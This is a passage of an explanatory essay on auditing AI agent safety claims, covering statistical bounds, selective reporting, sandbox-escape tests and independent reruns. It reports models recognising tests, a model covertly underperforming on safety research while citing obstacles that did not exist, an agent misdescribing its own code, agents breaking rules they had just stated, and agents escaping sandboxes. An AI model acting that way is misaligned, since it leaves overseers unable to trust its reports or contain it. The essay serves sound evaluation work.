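That second bound may still be too low, because a model can act on a suspicion it never writes down. Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports Anthropic as saying that its models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe. Researchers can look for signs of recognition in a model's internal calculations, but outsiders rarely have access to them. The written record is also getting less useful. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. Finding many written remarks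 about being tested is therefore good evidence against a clean score, but their absence does little to support one.

An organiser can also vary the cues on purpose, as peralice did by adding one line to the prompt. When the count is already zero, telling the agent about the test can't lower it, so it is more useful to remove cues and see whether violations appear.

### What to look for behind a clean score

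Most judges record only whether a violation occurred, so any attempt without one counts as safe. A reader of the transcripts should find out what happened in those attempts.

| What happened | What the transcript contains | How to count it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent resisted the attack | It read the hidden instruction, ignored it and finished the user's task | Clean |
| The agent refused ordinary work | A refusal of the user's own request | Separately, as a cost of the result |
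| The run crashed | An error code, or no final message | Leave it out, unless a violation came first |
| The agent never met the attack | It stopped before opening the email | Leave it out |
| The agent found the answers | It opened files or sites that the task did not require | As a violation if the rules forbid it, otherwise leave it out |

Suppose that 40 of the vendor's 500 attempts crashed, the agent refused to do any work in 110, and it gave up before reaching the hidden instruction in another 150. The agent then encountered the attack in only 200 attempts, so the upper bound is 1.5% instead of 0.6%.

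Refusals can account for a large part of a good score. When OpenAI tested Claude models for made-up facts, the models refused to answer as many as 70% of the questions. Counting only false statements would have made them look very accurate, but the answers they did give were often wrong.

Unfinished tasks are harder to spot, because the agent may give a false reason for stopping. According to thezvi's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, OpenAI noticed that when the model worked on safety research, it was abandoning solutions that worked and reporting obstacles that did not exist. In most of these sessions, the model's reasoning contained no obvious decision to do so, and OpenAI's monitors did not flag it. On otherwise matched tasks, the model met about 10% of the hidden criteria when the task was described as safety research and about 16% when it was described as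 capabilities work. If the email agent reports that the mail server is down, the reader should check whether it ever tried to connect.

The agent's account of a finished task needs the same check. peralice at first thought the grader's accusations against Fable 5.2 were mistaken, because the model's explanations sounded honest. But the code contained slightly different numbers from the ones the model had given when describing its solutions.

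For this reason, a judge should rely on records that the agent does not write. In REDAgentBench, a test by Alibaba Cloud and three universities, a violation counted only if the logs of the mail, file or banking service confirmed it. Sečkár reports in *Agentické systémy porušujú bezpečnostné pravidlá, ktoré tesne predtým samy uviedli* that in 510 of 2,846 confirmed violations, the agent had stated the rule before breaking it. In 156 of those, it had also acknowledged that the action was forbidden or that it lacked permission. A judge that read only those statements could easily have marked the attempts as safe.

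## Choosing which runs to report: Llama 4 and a sandbox test

Reading transcripts only helps with the runs a vendor discloses. If the email vendor tested 27 versions of its agent and published a complete, genuine record of one, readers would learn nothing about the other 26. The number 27 comes from a real case that concerned popularity rather than safety.

### Meta's private variants

Chatbot Arena is a public website that ranks language models by vote. A visitor enters a prompt, receives replies from two unnamed models and picks the better reply. The site turns the votes into a score for each model, and beating a strong model raises the score more than beating a weak one.

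When Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, one of them, Maverick, quickly rose to second place. *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta* reports that users were confused because they did not find the model that good. According to the article, the likely reason is that Meta had entered a version "optimized for conversationality" that differed slightly from the one users could get.

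That version was one of many Meta tested on the site. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, sampled votes there from January to March 2025 and found 27 unreleased Meta models under false names. Meta had another 16 on the site's separate ranking for models that read images. Google had ten on the main ranking, the startup Reka had one, and academic laboratories had none. The site let companies test such variants privately and publish only their preferred variant's score.

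Singh and colleagues think the practice began before the period they sampled. In November 2024, a Google model took first place on the 14th, an OpenAI model on the 20th and another Google model on the 21st. A company can hardly develop a new model in a week, so Google had probably been testing several at once. Eight of the 13 researchers worked at Cohere, which competes with these companies and has its own models on the site. The researchers disclose this. The site's reply did not dispute that private testing took place.

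### Why the best of many scores is too high

A Chatbot Arena score is an estimate from a limited number of votes, so it depends partly on luck. A company that tests several variants and publishes only the highest score selects for luck as well as quality. Even if all the scores come from the same distribution, the highest one is expected to be above the mean. If that distribution is normal, the highest of 27 scores is on average about two standard deviations above the mean.

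Singh and colleagues simulated the effect, but they report a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. These figures can't both be right for the same simulation, because adding variants never lowers the expected maximum. The direction of the effect is clear, but neither figure is reliable enough to quote.

Their experiment on the real site is more useful. They entered two identical copies of a Cohere model without telling the site they were identical. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

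LMArena, which runs the site, objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the scores of the identical copies have overlapping margins of error, so the difference is only statistical noise. That is correct, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because a company that may pick the higher score can exploit noise. The margins were about 21 points either way, so the best of 27 identical copies would score roughly 20 points too high on average, more than the gap between the two copies in the experiment.

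Further votes on the published model would gradually reduce the effect of that luck. But a safety challenge usually ends before the vendor announces the result, so no later attempts can correct a zero that was due to luck.

Extra entries also help a company prepare by giving it more data to train on. When Singh and colleagues went from one variant on the site to three, the share of prompts they collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. In a separate experiment, they raised the proportion of training data that came from the site from none to 70%, and the win rate on a related test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. In a safety challenge, a vendor with many private entries could likewise collect more of the attacks and train its agent on them.

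### The site's reply and its later rules

LMArena denied favouring large companies. It wrote that any provider could submit as many variants as the site had capacity for, and that large laboratories submitted more because they developed more. According to The Decoder, it also defended private testing as a legitimate way to find out which variant users like best. TechCrunch reports that LMArena rejected the call to publish the scores of unreleased models, saying that doing so "makes no sense".

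This is a reasonable defence of private testing. People who use an email agent benefit if the vendor tries 27 versions and sells the safest. But the vendor should then test the chosen version again on new items and publish that result, because the score used to select it is biased.

The site has since tightened its rules on which model a score describes. LMArena (2025) limited the ranking to generally available models in its September policy and began recording changes to its methods in a public log. The site, now called Arena, requires a company that wants a score for an unreleased model to confirm in writing that it will release the identical model (Arena, 2026). If the released model differs, or does not appear within two weeks of the score, Arena removes the model from the ranking until it can test the public version.

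These rules would have caught the mismatch between the two versions of Maverick. They do less to prevent selective reporting, since a company can promise that its tested and released models are identical without disclosing how many other models it tried. Singh and colleagues had gone further, asking for permanent publication of every score, including those of private variants, and a public limit on private variants, such as three at a time for each company.

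### How 27 tries produce a clean safety test

Selection can do more damage in a safety test, because the vendor needs only one perfect run. Suppose the email agent breaks its rule in 3% of attempts and the test has 100 items. The chance of a clean run is

0.97^100 ≈ 4.8%.

If the vendor makes 27 independent tries, the chance that at least one is clean is

1 − (1 − 0.97^100)^27 ≈ 73%.

The vendor can then announce 0 violations in 100 attempts. The zero-event formula gives an upper bound of 2.95% on the violation rate, just below the true rate of 3%. All 27 runs together would contain about 81 violations in 2,700 attempts, which would clearly show that the agent was unsafe.

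A reader who knows the number of tries can correct the bound. Instead of asking which violation rate gives one clean run 5% of the time, the reader asks which rate gives at least one clean run in k tries 5% of the time. For k tries of n items each, the answer is

p = 1 − (1 − 0.95^(1/k))^(1/n).

With 27 tries of 100 items, the bound is 6.1%, about twice the figure the vendor would quote.

A longer test is harder to pass by luck, but that doesn't help much if violations are rare:

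| True violation rate | Items per run | Chance that one run is clean | Chance of a clean run in 27 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 100 | 4.8% | 73% |
| 3% | 500 | Below 0.001% | Below 0.001% |
| 1% | 500 | 0.7% | 16% |
| 0.5% | 500 | 8% | 90% |

These figures assume the tries are independent. If all 27 versions fail on the same few emails, the extra tries hardly help the vendor. The tries are more likely to be independent if each uses a new random sample of emails, as when a vendor chooses its own seed, or if the agent's behaviour varies a lot from run to run.

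A vendor can report results selectively without intending to deceive anyone. Developers often have several candidate versions, test them all and choose the one with the best results. The staff who write the announcement may know only about that version.

### Nine models in Perplexity's sandbox

A test of Perplexity's sandbox shows that the choice of what to count can matter as much as the choice of runs. A sandbox is a closed environment where an AI agent can run programs without affecting anything outside. Perplexity, an AI search company, introduced one called SPACE for its agent Computer in July 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Perplexity launches secure sandbox to make its AI agents secure and powerful* (2026). SPACE runs each task in a virtual machine, a simulated computer inside a real one (the host). It also controls which network connections the agent may make, and does so from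 outside the virtual machine, as Goodtech's *Agents IA en roue libre* (2026) explains.

In September 2026, Perplexity and the chip maker NVIDIA reported that nine AI models had made 108 attempts to break out, and that none had escaped from the virtual machine. Four of the models did reach a network address that the sandbox should have blocked. The companies closed the gaps and repeated the tests, and the sandbox held.

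Perplexity and NVIDIA both had an interest in a good result. Perplexity was testing its own product, and NVIDIA offers sandbox software as part of a safety platform that Perplexity supports, according to ITPro's *Nvidia unveils safety platform that could have stopped Hugging Face attack*. Both companies deserve credit for reporting the four failures, which an outsider might never have discovered.

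Whether the test found any violations depends on what the rule forbids. If it forbids only escape from the virtual machine, there were 0 violations in 108 attempts. If it also forbids reaching a blocked address, there were at least four violations, a rate of at least 3.7%, and nearly half the models broke the rule.

A company that runs agents on confidential files needs both rules, because an agent that can send data to a forbidden address can leak a file without leaving the virtual machine. Goodtech introduces the test with recent cases in which agents got onto the open web and broke into the AI site Hugging Face and Australian government servers. Unauthorised connections were central to those cases, but the article's main result is that no model reached the host, and its headline calls the sandbox inviolable.

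The subheading of FAR.AI's press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), omits a similar qualification. It states that the two best models "did not fail once", but the leaderboard's zeros are counts of universal jailbreaks only.

### What 108 attempts can support

If the companies divided the attempts evenly, each model made 12. The upper bound on the escape rate is then 22% for a single model, compared with 2.7% for all 108 attempts together.

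The lower figure applies to the average over this mix of models, so one model could still be much more dangerous than the rest. Suppose one model could escape in 10% of attempts and the other eight never could. The average escape rate would be 1.1%, and the chance of seeing no escape in 12 attempts by the dangerous model would be 28%. A customer who plans to run the strongest model should therefore use the bound of 22%. For that customer, 100 attempts by the strongest model would have been more informative than 12 by each of nine models.

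The number of attempts is uncertain. In its article of 19 October, Goodtech reports 118 attempts instead of 108, still with nine models and no breach of the host. The extra ten may be the repeated tests after the repair or come from a later test. Adding them lowers the combined bound only slightly, to 2.5%, but they shouldn't count as ten new trials if they repeat earlier attempts.

### Why a repaired system needs new items

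Repeating the old attempts is a sensible way to check a repair, because it shows whether attempts that once reached the blocked address now fail. But the engineers knew exactly which attempts they had to stop, so the clean result is only weak evidence that no undiscovered gaps remain.

Suppose the sandbox had 20 gaps and the test found four. After the engineers close those four, the same attempts will probably all fail when repeated, although 16 gaps remain. The vendor could then truthfully report no violations in the latest run.

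If all four models used the same gap, closing it may have solved most of the problem. If each model found a different gap in a single attempt, more gaps are likely. The Good–Turing estimate, a standard statistical rule, gives the chance that the next attempt finds a new gap as the number of gaps seen exactly once divided by the number of attempts. With four different gaps, that is 4/108, or about 3.7%. A report on a repair should therefore state how many separate gaps there were and how many attempts used each, which it can do without explaining how the gaps worked.

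New gaps can turn up after repairs. SC Media's *AI agent repeatedly escapes virtual machine in security test* describes a different test, in which an agent escaped from a virtual machine and then found another way out after the researcher updated the host.

To support a claim that fewer than 3% of attempts reach a blocked address, the companies would need 99 new attempts against the repaired sandbox, none of which reaches one. The people who write these attempts should not know what the engineers changed. If an attempt succeeds and the companies repair the sandbox again, the count has to start again with another set of new attempts, and the report should include the earlier rounds.

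Such items could come from public tests such as AISI's SandboxEscapeBench, which measures whether agents can break out of containers, a lighter form of isolation than a virtual machine. Each container sits inside a hardened virtual machine, so an agent that escapes the container still can't reach real systems. An organiser would have to adapt the test for SPACE, and since it is public, the vendor and the models may already have seen it.

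### What would prevent selective reporting

The most direct remedy is to register the test plan, which means publishing a dated copy before the first run. The plan should state the exact version of the system, the number of attempts for each model, how the organiser will choose the items, the rule for ending the test, and what happens after a repair. If part of the plan must stay secret, the organiser can publish a commitment to that part instead.

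Leading medical journals require researchers to register clinical trials before the first patient joins. Registration is easier to get round in AI testing, because a trial takes months while an agent can answer 100 emails in minutes. A vendor could run the test privately 27 times, wait for a clean run and then register a plan for it. The organiser can prevent this by drawing new emails after registration. An earlier clean run does not improve the agent's odds on the new emails, so an agent with a violation rate of 3% still has only a 4.8% chance of answering all 100 without a violation.

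The organiser should also number every submission on arrival and keep it in a log, even if the vendor withdraws it. The log could hide the names of unreleased products, which would meet part of LMArena's objection. An entry such as "27 versions tested, one without violations" would be enough to show readers that the clean result was exceptional. Limiting the number of submissions also helps. With three tries instead of 27, the chance of at least one clean run in the example falls from 73% to 14%.

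Results can also disappear after publication. Singh and colleagues found that Chatbot Arena had almost stopped showing voters 205 of its 243 public models without announcing it, while its official list of retired models named only 47. A safety log should keep the results of retired systems and state why each system was removed, because otherwise the remaining entries may look safer than the full set.

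The plan should define beforehand which runs count as invalid, using a rule that doesn't depend on their results. If the vendor may call a run invalid after reading the transcript, it can discard a violation by blaming the test software. The report should give the number of invalid runs and the reason for each.

Finally, the organiser should keep the same definition of a violation from the plan to the announcement. If it finds during the test that the definition is too narrow, it can add a second count under a wider one, but it should still report the first.

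The sandbox test met these conditions only in part:

| Remedy | Did the sandbox test meet it? |
|---|---|
| Test plan registered beforehand | No public plan is known |
| Log kept by an independent organiser | No, since the sandbox's maker helped run the test |
| Withdrawn and failed runs reported | Partly: the companies disclosed the four models that reached a blocked address, but there is no public log to show whether they left out other runs |
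| Fixed definition of a violation | Partly: they separated escapes from blocked connections, but without a registered plan, outsiders can't tell when they chose "escape" as the main measure |

Perplexity has since made it easier for others to fill some of these gaps. In October it released SPACE as open-source software, as Albergotti (2026) reports in *Perplexity to give away its AI security software*. Outsiders can now inspect the code, write attempts that Perplexity has never seen and run them on their own computers.

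## Who reruns the test: IntelliVision's claim of zero bias and today's evaluators

Few vendors release their software as Perplexity did, so usually only someone with access that the public lacks can check a claim of zero. Sometimes there is no test to repeat. IntelliVision, a company in San Jose, California, sells face recognition software that lets residents operate home security systems by scanning their faces. From late 2018 to early 2024, it advertised "zero gender or racial bias" on its website. In December 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which acts against deceptive advertising, alleged that the company had no evidence for this claim.

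### What IntelliVision had, and what NIST had found

According to the FTC's *Complaint*, IntelliVision had no testing that supported the claim. It had sent its software to NIST in 2019, 2022 and 2023, and the public results contradicted its advertising because error rates differed by sex and region of birth. Although the company had also told trade customers that its accuracy was among the highest on the market, none of its algorithms was in NIST's top 100 in December 2023 on one measure, how often software fails to match two photos of the same person.

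Anyone who followed the field had reason to doubt the claim by 2019, because most of IntelliVision's industry had not solved the problem of bias. That December, NIST published tests of nearly 200 face recognition algorithms on more than 18 million photos, and most of the algorithms were more accurate for some groups than for others.

The company also said it had trained its software on millions of faces. The FTC alleged that it had used photos of about 100,000 people and generated variants of them. Counting those variants as separate faces would be like counting ten runs of one scenario as ten tests, since a new angle or lighting adds little information about people outside the collection.

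Even a good test could not have shown that the bias was zero. Suppose the software wrongly rejects 10 of 1,000 men and 10 of 1,000 women. The observed difference is zero, but the 95% margin of error on it is

1.96 × √(2 × 0.01 × 0.99 / 1,000) ≈ 0.9 percentage points.

The true rates could therefore differ by almost as much as the error rate. A company with this result could accurately say that it found no difference larger than about one percentage point.

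The word "bias" was a further problem because it has several meanings. In *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, Ferguson (2024) wrote that the FTC's case did not settle which meaning is correct. He argued that IntelliVision could have specified one, but because it didn't, it had to support every reasonable interpretation, including equal error rates for all groups. By the same reasoning, a vendor that advertises "zero violations" without publishing its rule would need evidence for both the broad reading (the agent did nothing harmful) and the narrow one (the agent never escaped from its virtual machine).

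### What the FTC ordered

Bloomberg Law's *FTC Settles IntelliVision Deceptive Facial Recognition Claims* (2025) reports that IntelliVision settled without admitting or denying the allegations and that the FTC made the order final in January 2025. Under the FTC's *Decision and Order*, the company may not claim that its face recognition is accurate or unbiased unless it already has "competent and reliable testing" to support the claim. Such testing must draw on professional expertise in the field and use a method that experts generally accept as giving accurate and reliable results. Qualified people must conduct and evaluate it objectively.

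The record-keeping rules would suit a safety challenge with little change:

| IntelliVision must record | The equivalent for the email agent |
|---|---|
| Dates and results of all tests | Every run, including those with violations |
| Number of images, and number of different people in them | Number of attempts, and number of different scenarios |
| How it altered images to make variants | How it turned one attack into several |
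| Anything that qualifies or contradicts the results | Complaints, disputed verdicts and violations in daily use |

IntelliVision must keep evidence that contradicts its zero-bias claim for five years after it last makes the claim. The FTC can demand records on ten days' notice, and each breach of the order can cost the company up to $51,744.

Outsiders still depend on the FTC to check the company's claims under the order. The order does not require an independent tester, so the "qualified persons" may be employees. Nor does the company have to publish its records. If the company relies on an outside tester and can't reasonably obtain all the documentation, it only has to keep what is available. A safety vendor under the same rule might never have the transcripts its own claim is based on.

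The FTC was also slow to act, announcing its case about six years after the advertising began. The FTC's priorities can also change. In December 2025, it set aside a 2024 order against another AI company, Rytr, partly because it considered the order a burden on innovation. An FTC official objected to condemning a technology merely because someone could misuse it. That objection hardly applies to IntelliVision, because the case against it concerned its own advertising.

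### How NIST tests software that vendors keep secret

The FTC could compare IntelliVision's advertising with public results because NIST runs the vendors' software itself. Its procedure comes from NIST's *Application and Agreement to Participate in the Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2021) and from the answers to developers' questions by Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test Ongoing Frequently Asked Questions*:

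1. The developer sends compiled software, which a computer can run but people can't easily read. It encrypts and signs the files, and NIST promises not to pass them on.
2. NIST runs the software on a few validation images to check that it produces the same output as on the developer's computers. If it doesn't, the developer can send a corrected version or ask NIST to continue anyway.
3. NIST runs the full test on photos that developers never see. The software may not learn from them or contact a server. If it tries to connect to one, NIST stops all tests for that organisation and deletes its reports.
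4. NIST publishes all the results under the developer's name. A developer can withdraw without a trace only before NIST receives the software.

Developers may submit a new version only once every four months, partly to limit how fast they can tune their software to the hidden photos. If NIST finds an error in its own test, it can rerun the software it holds. NIST has renamed the tests but kept the procedures. *Biometric Update* still reports on new entrants in *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*.

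This procedure addresses several of the ways a claim of zero can mislead. The vendor doesn't count its own errors, never sees the test items, and can't enter 27 versions in a month and publish the best result. But the procedure doesn't show that the tested system is the one on sale, since under NIST's agreement a submission need not be a commercial product. A company could send NIST a slower, more accurate version than the one in its customers' homes.

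Face recognition software is easier to hand over than a large language model because it runs offline and its makers already ship it to customers. The owner of a closed model will seldom give anyone the weights, although an enclave could let an organiser run the model without seeing them. Many agent vendors don't own the model they use. If the email vendor rents its model from another company, it can give the organiser everything it built itself (instructions, filters and tool settings), and the organiser can rent the same model.

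A competition format from 2020 went further by having entrants submit the procedure for training an agent. The organisers retrained every entry in a controlled setting, which guaranteed that someone else could reproduce the result. Retraining on held-out material also let them check that a method worked beyond the environments its developers had practised on.

Retraining a frontier model would cost far too much for a safety challenge, but an organiser could rebuild the email agent from the vendor's list of parts. If the rebuilt agent broke the rule and the vendor's didn't, the vendor probably left something off the list.

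### Who could rerun a safety challenge

Several kinds of organisation could do for AI agents what NIST does for face recognition, though each has a weakness.

| Who reruns the test | Access | Skill | Money | Conflict of interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The vendor | Complete | Knows the system best | Ample | Wants a zero |
| A firm the vendor pays | Whatever the contract allows | Often high | The vendor's fee | Wants the next contract |
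| The organiser | Test items, judge and logs, but perhaps not the system | Knows the test best | Sponsors or entry fees | Wants its challenge to look sound |
| A rival | The public product | High | Ample | Gains from finding a violation |
| A nonprofit | The public product, or more by agreement | Varies | Grants, sometimes fees | May need the vendor's goodwill for access |
| A government institute | The public product, or more by agreement | High in a few countries | Taxes | Political pressure |

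A vendor that reruns its own test can catch its bookkeeping mistakes, but it gives a sceptic no new reason to trust it. A rival is biased towards finding violations and may define them too broadly or test an unusual configuration, so someone neutral should judge the results. With a neutral judge, that bias is useful because the rival will look hard for violations and has engineers who can find them.

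Nonprofits can publish unwelcome results about the public version of a product, as FAR.AI does with its leaderboard. But they need the company's permission to test a version before release or read a model's reasoning, and a company that dislikes one report can refuse access for the next.

#### Access and the right to publish

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that assesses AI companies' safety practices, compared what eight companies allowed outside evaluators to do in 2025. Much of the information came from the companies themselves, and their practices may have changed since.

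| Company | Longest continuous access before release | When evaluators could publish |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Not stated | After company review and possible redaction |
| OpenAI | Two to three weeks | Freely, for independent tests of a released model, otherwise after company review |
| Google DeepMind | Three to five weeks | Not stated |
| xAI | More than five weeks | After company review and possible redaction |
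| Z.ai | Not stated | Freely, once the model was out |

The comparison listed no outside evaluations for Meta, DeepSeek or Alibaba.

Three weeks is plenty of time to repeat 500 attempts but may be too short to develop good new attacks. Company review is a bigger obstacle. A review that removes trade secrets is reasonable, but if the company can also remove results, readers can't tell whether a report that mentions no violations means that none were found. OpenAI had the final say on which outside findings went into its system cards. Google DeepMind paid its evaluators without naming them, and its own experts, rather than the evaluators, rated how serious the harmful outputs were.

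Some evaluators received models without filters or without safety training. These versions help show what a model can do, but a claim of zero violations describes the product with its safeguards on. An evaluator needs both versions to measure how much the safeguards contribute.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI sets a higher standard. As the Future of Life Institute summarises it, companies that sign must give qualified outside evaluators adequate access, information, time and resources. These companies may not store or analyse the evaluators' test inputs without permission. A company can skip the outside evaluation if it can show that its model is as safe as one already assessed, or if it can't find an evaluator after reasonable efforts.

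#### What OpenAI asks evaluators to report

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends that evaluators state exactly which claim they are testing. To test a claim about safeguards, they should use the strongest credible attack for the relevant kind of attacker. Their report should describe the tested system, the effort they spent and the harness (the software that gives a model tools, memory and further tries). It should also explain how they checked for cheating, leaked answers, refusals, broken tasks and signs that the model recognised the test.

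Attackers can also use a harness. When AISI tested GPT-5.5's safeguards against misuse for cyberattacks, its experts used a programming agent to build software that applied one successful approach across many requests, and they found a universal jailbreak. Evaluators who only typed requests by hand might have reported no failures for the same model.

OpenAI also describes a test by Apollo Research of whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately do badly when it had reason to think that a high score could block its release. The model still answered correctly, but in 52% of those samples its reasoning contained clear signs that it suspected an alignment test, compared with none in the control samples. An evaluator who saw only the answers would have been more reassured than the evidence justified.

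The recommendations are good, and most would improve a vendor's own report too. But the playbook doesn't address who should pay evaluators or who decides whether they may publish. An evaluator could follow every recommendation and still have to hand its findings to a client that keeps them private.

#### Paid evaluators

Evaluators need salaries, and a test can still be useful when the vendor pays for it. Apollo Research asks its clients to pay a fair market price but refuses any fee that depends on the outcome. It also turns down other grants or investments from organisations it evaluates, and staff with a financial interest in a company take no part in testing it.

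These rules remove the crudest incentives, but evaluators still hope for repeat business, and one that often embarrasses its clients may lose them to a more lenient competitor. Trajectory Labs, which tested Claude Code for Anthropic, would face the same pressure however honestly it worked. Vendors can also hire several evaluators and quote only the one that found no problems. A vendor should therefore name every evaluator it hired to test a claim.

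Gray Swan, by contrast, launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker in December 2026 with 17 benchmarks. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that the company says it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls the findings. But it also works for companies it ranks. OpenAI used its platform to test GPT-5, and Nvidia helped it develop 12 new benchmarks.

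The published results give some reason to trust it. An open Nvidia model did worst on prompt injection, with attackers succeeding 94.3% of the time within 15 attacks, so the partnership evidently didn't protect Nvidia from a bad score. Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best, at 2.3%. Nvidia's score doesn't rule out gentler treatment elsewhere, such as in the choice of attacks. Readers could judge such conflicts better if evaluators disclosed how much of their income comes from each company they rank.

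#### Government institutes and the White House accord

Government institutes don't need vendors' fees. AISI and the American CAISI both tested GPT-5 for OpenAI, and AISI examined an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5. But an institute may depend on companies for access and on politicians for its budget. In China, Z.ai worked with an academy under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, which also has industrial policy to consider.

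American politics also affects private evaluators. Eastland reports in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* that officials distrusted many safety evaluators because of their ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to calculate how to do the most good. David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, had dismissed outside assessments as "pseudoscience". Even good auditors will persuade fewer people if one political camp rejects them in advance.

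Six AI companies nevertheless included outside audits in the accord they signed with the White House in September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary, and Eastland says it has no legal weight. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. Each also aims to have an independent board committee review its compliance by the end of January 2027 (Reuters, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*).

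These auditors could become useful for checking claims of zero violations, because their job is to assess whether a company's controls and monitoring work as intended. With access to internal logs, they could count unreported runs or compare test results with violations in daily use. But the accord doesn't appoint a common auditor or specify a testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* explains, so two companies could pass very different audits. The auditors report to the board committee, so outsiders will learn the findings only if someone publishes them.

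No single organisation in the table has good access, strong attackers and no stake in the result, but an organiser can combine several. A government institute or an enclave could hold the frozen system, rivals and independent specialists could write the new attacks, and judges who don't know which vendor's system was tested could decide what counts as a violation.

### How to carry out a rerun

For the email agent, a sound rerun would go as follows:

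1. **Choose and pay the evaluator.** The organiser picks the evaluator and pays a fixed fee from a fund to which all entrants contribute. The vendor may object to a conflict of interest but can't choose a replacement.
2. **Freeze the system.** The vendor keeps the tested version available for an agreed period, perhaps six months, and the evaluator checks it against the published hash. If customers now use a newer version, the evaluator tests that separately.
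3. **Check the setup.** As in NIST's validation step, both sides run a few harmless emails and compare the results. This catches a missing filter or a wrong setting before it causes a dispute.
4. **Repeat the original 500 emails.** This part checks the vendor's count.
5. **Run 500 fresh emails.** People who haven't seen the agent's earlier transcripts write them to the same specification, after the vendor has frozen the agent.
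6. **Run a weaker agent on both sets.** If it breaks the rule about equally often on each, the two sets are probably of similar difficulty.
7. **Read the logs.** The evaluator receives every transcript from both the original test and the rerun, with tool calls, crashes and any written reasoning. It can also ask the mail server's operator what the agent really sent.
8. **Publish.** The vendor gets two weeks to correct facts and request the removal of secrets. It can't delay the report further or remove the number of attempts, violations and invalid runs.

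Fresh emails are the most expensive part, but a test with 500 of them will more often than not find no violations when the true rate is one in 1,000. An organiser that can't afford more should at least say so beside the result.

All parties should agree before the rerun what they will do if the results differ. Otherwise the vendor can call every new violation a mistake by the evaluator, and the evaluator can treat every difference as proof of cheating. The limits below use the same 5% standard as the earlier tolerance for hosted models:

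| Result of the rerun | Likely explanation | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| No violations | The claim survives | The vendor may quote the bound from the fresh emails, 0.6% |
| One to four violations on the original emails | Possibly chance | The vendor reports both counts and stops advertising "zero" |
| Five or more on the original emails | A changed system, a different judge or a false count | A third party compares the two sets of transcripts |
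| One to four violations on the fresh emails | Possibly chance | The vendor stops advertising "zero" and quotes the bound from the fresh emails |
| Five or more on the fresh emails | Leakage, or harder emails | The weaker agent's results help to decide which |

If 500 new emails produce two violations, for example, the upper bound on the violation rate rises from 0.6% to about 1.3%. The vendor shouldn't lower that bound by adding the original 500 clean attempts, because its developers may have seen those emails.

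Interpreting the last row requires the weaker agent's results. Suppose the weaker agent breaks the rule on 40 of the original emails and 42 of the fresh ones, while the vendor's agent breaks it on none of the original and six of the fresh. The fresh emails are hardly more difficult, and chance alone would put all six violations in the fresh set only about 1.6% of the time, so leakage becomes the main suspected cause. If the weaker agent had instead failed on 40 and 120, the fresh emails would probably be harder, and the vendor's first result could be honest but overstate how well its agent follows the rule.

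Some disagreements will be about a verdict rather than a count. For instance, the agent might send a supplier a link to a file when the rule mentions only sending files. Three judges accepted by both sides beforehand should decide such cases by majority, without knowing which run a transcript comes from. The report should include the disputed transcripts, with private details removed, so that readers who disagree with a decision can recalculate the result.
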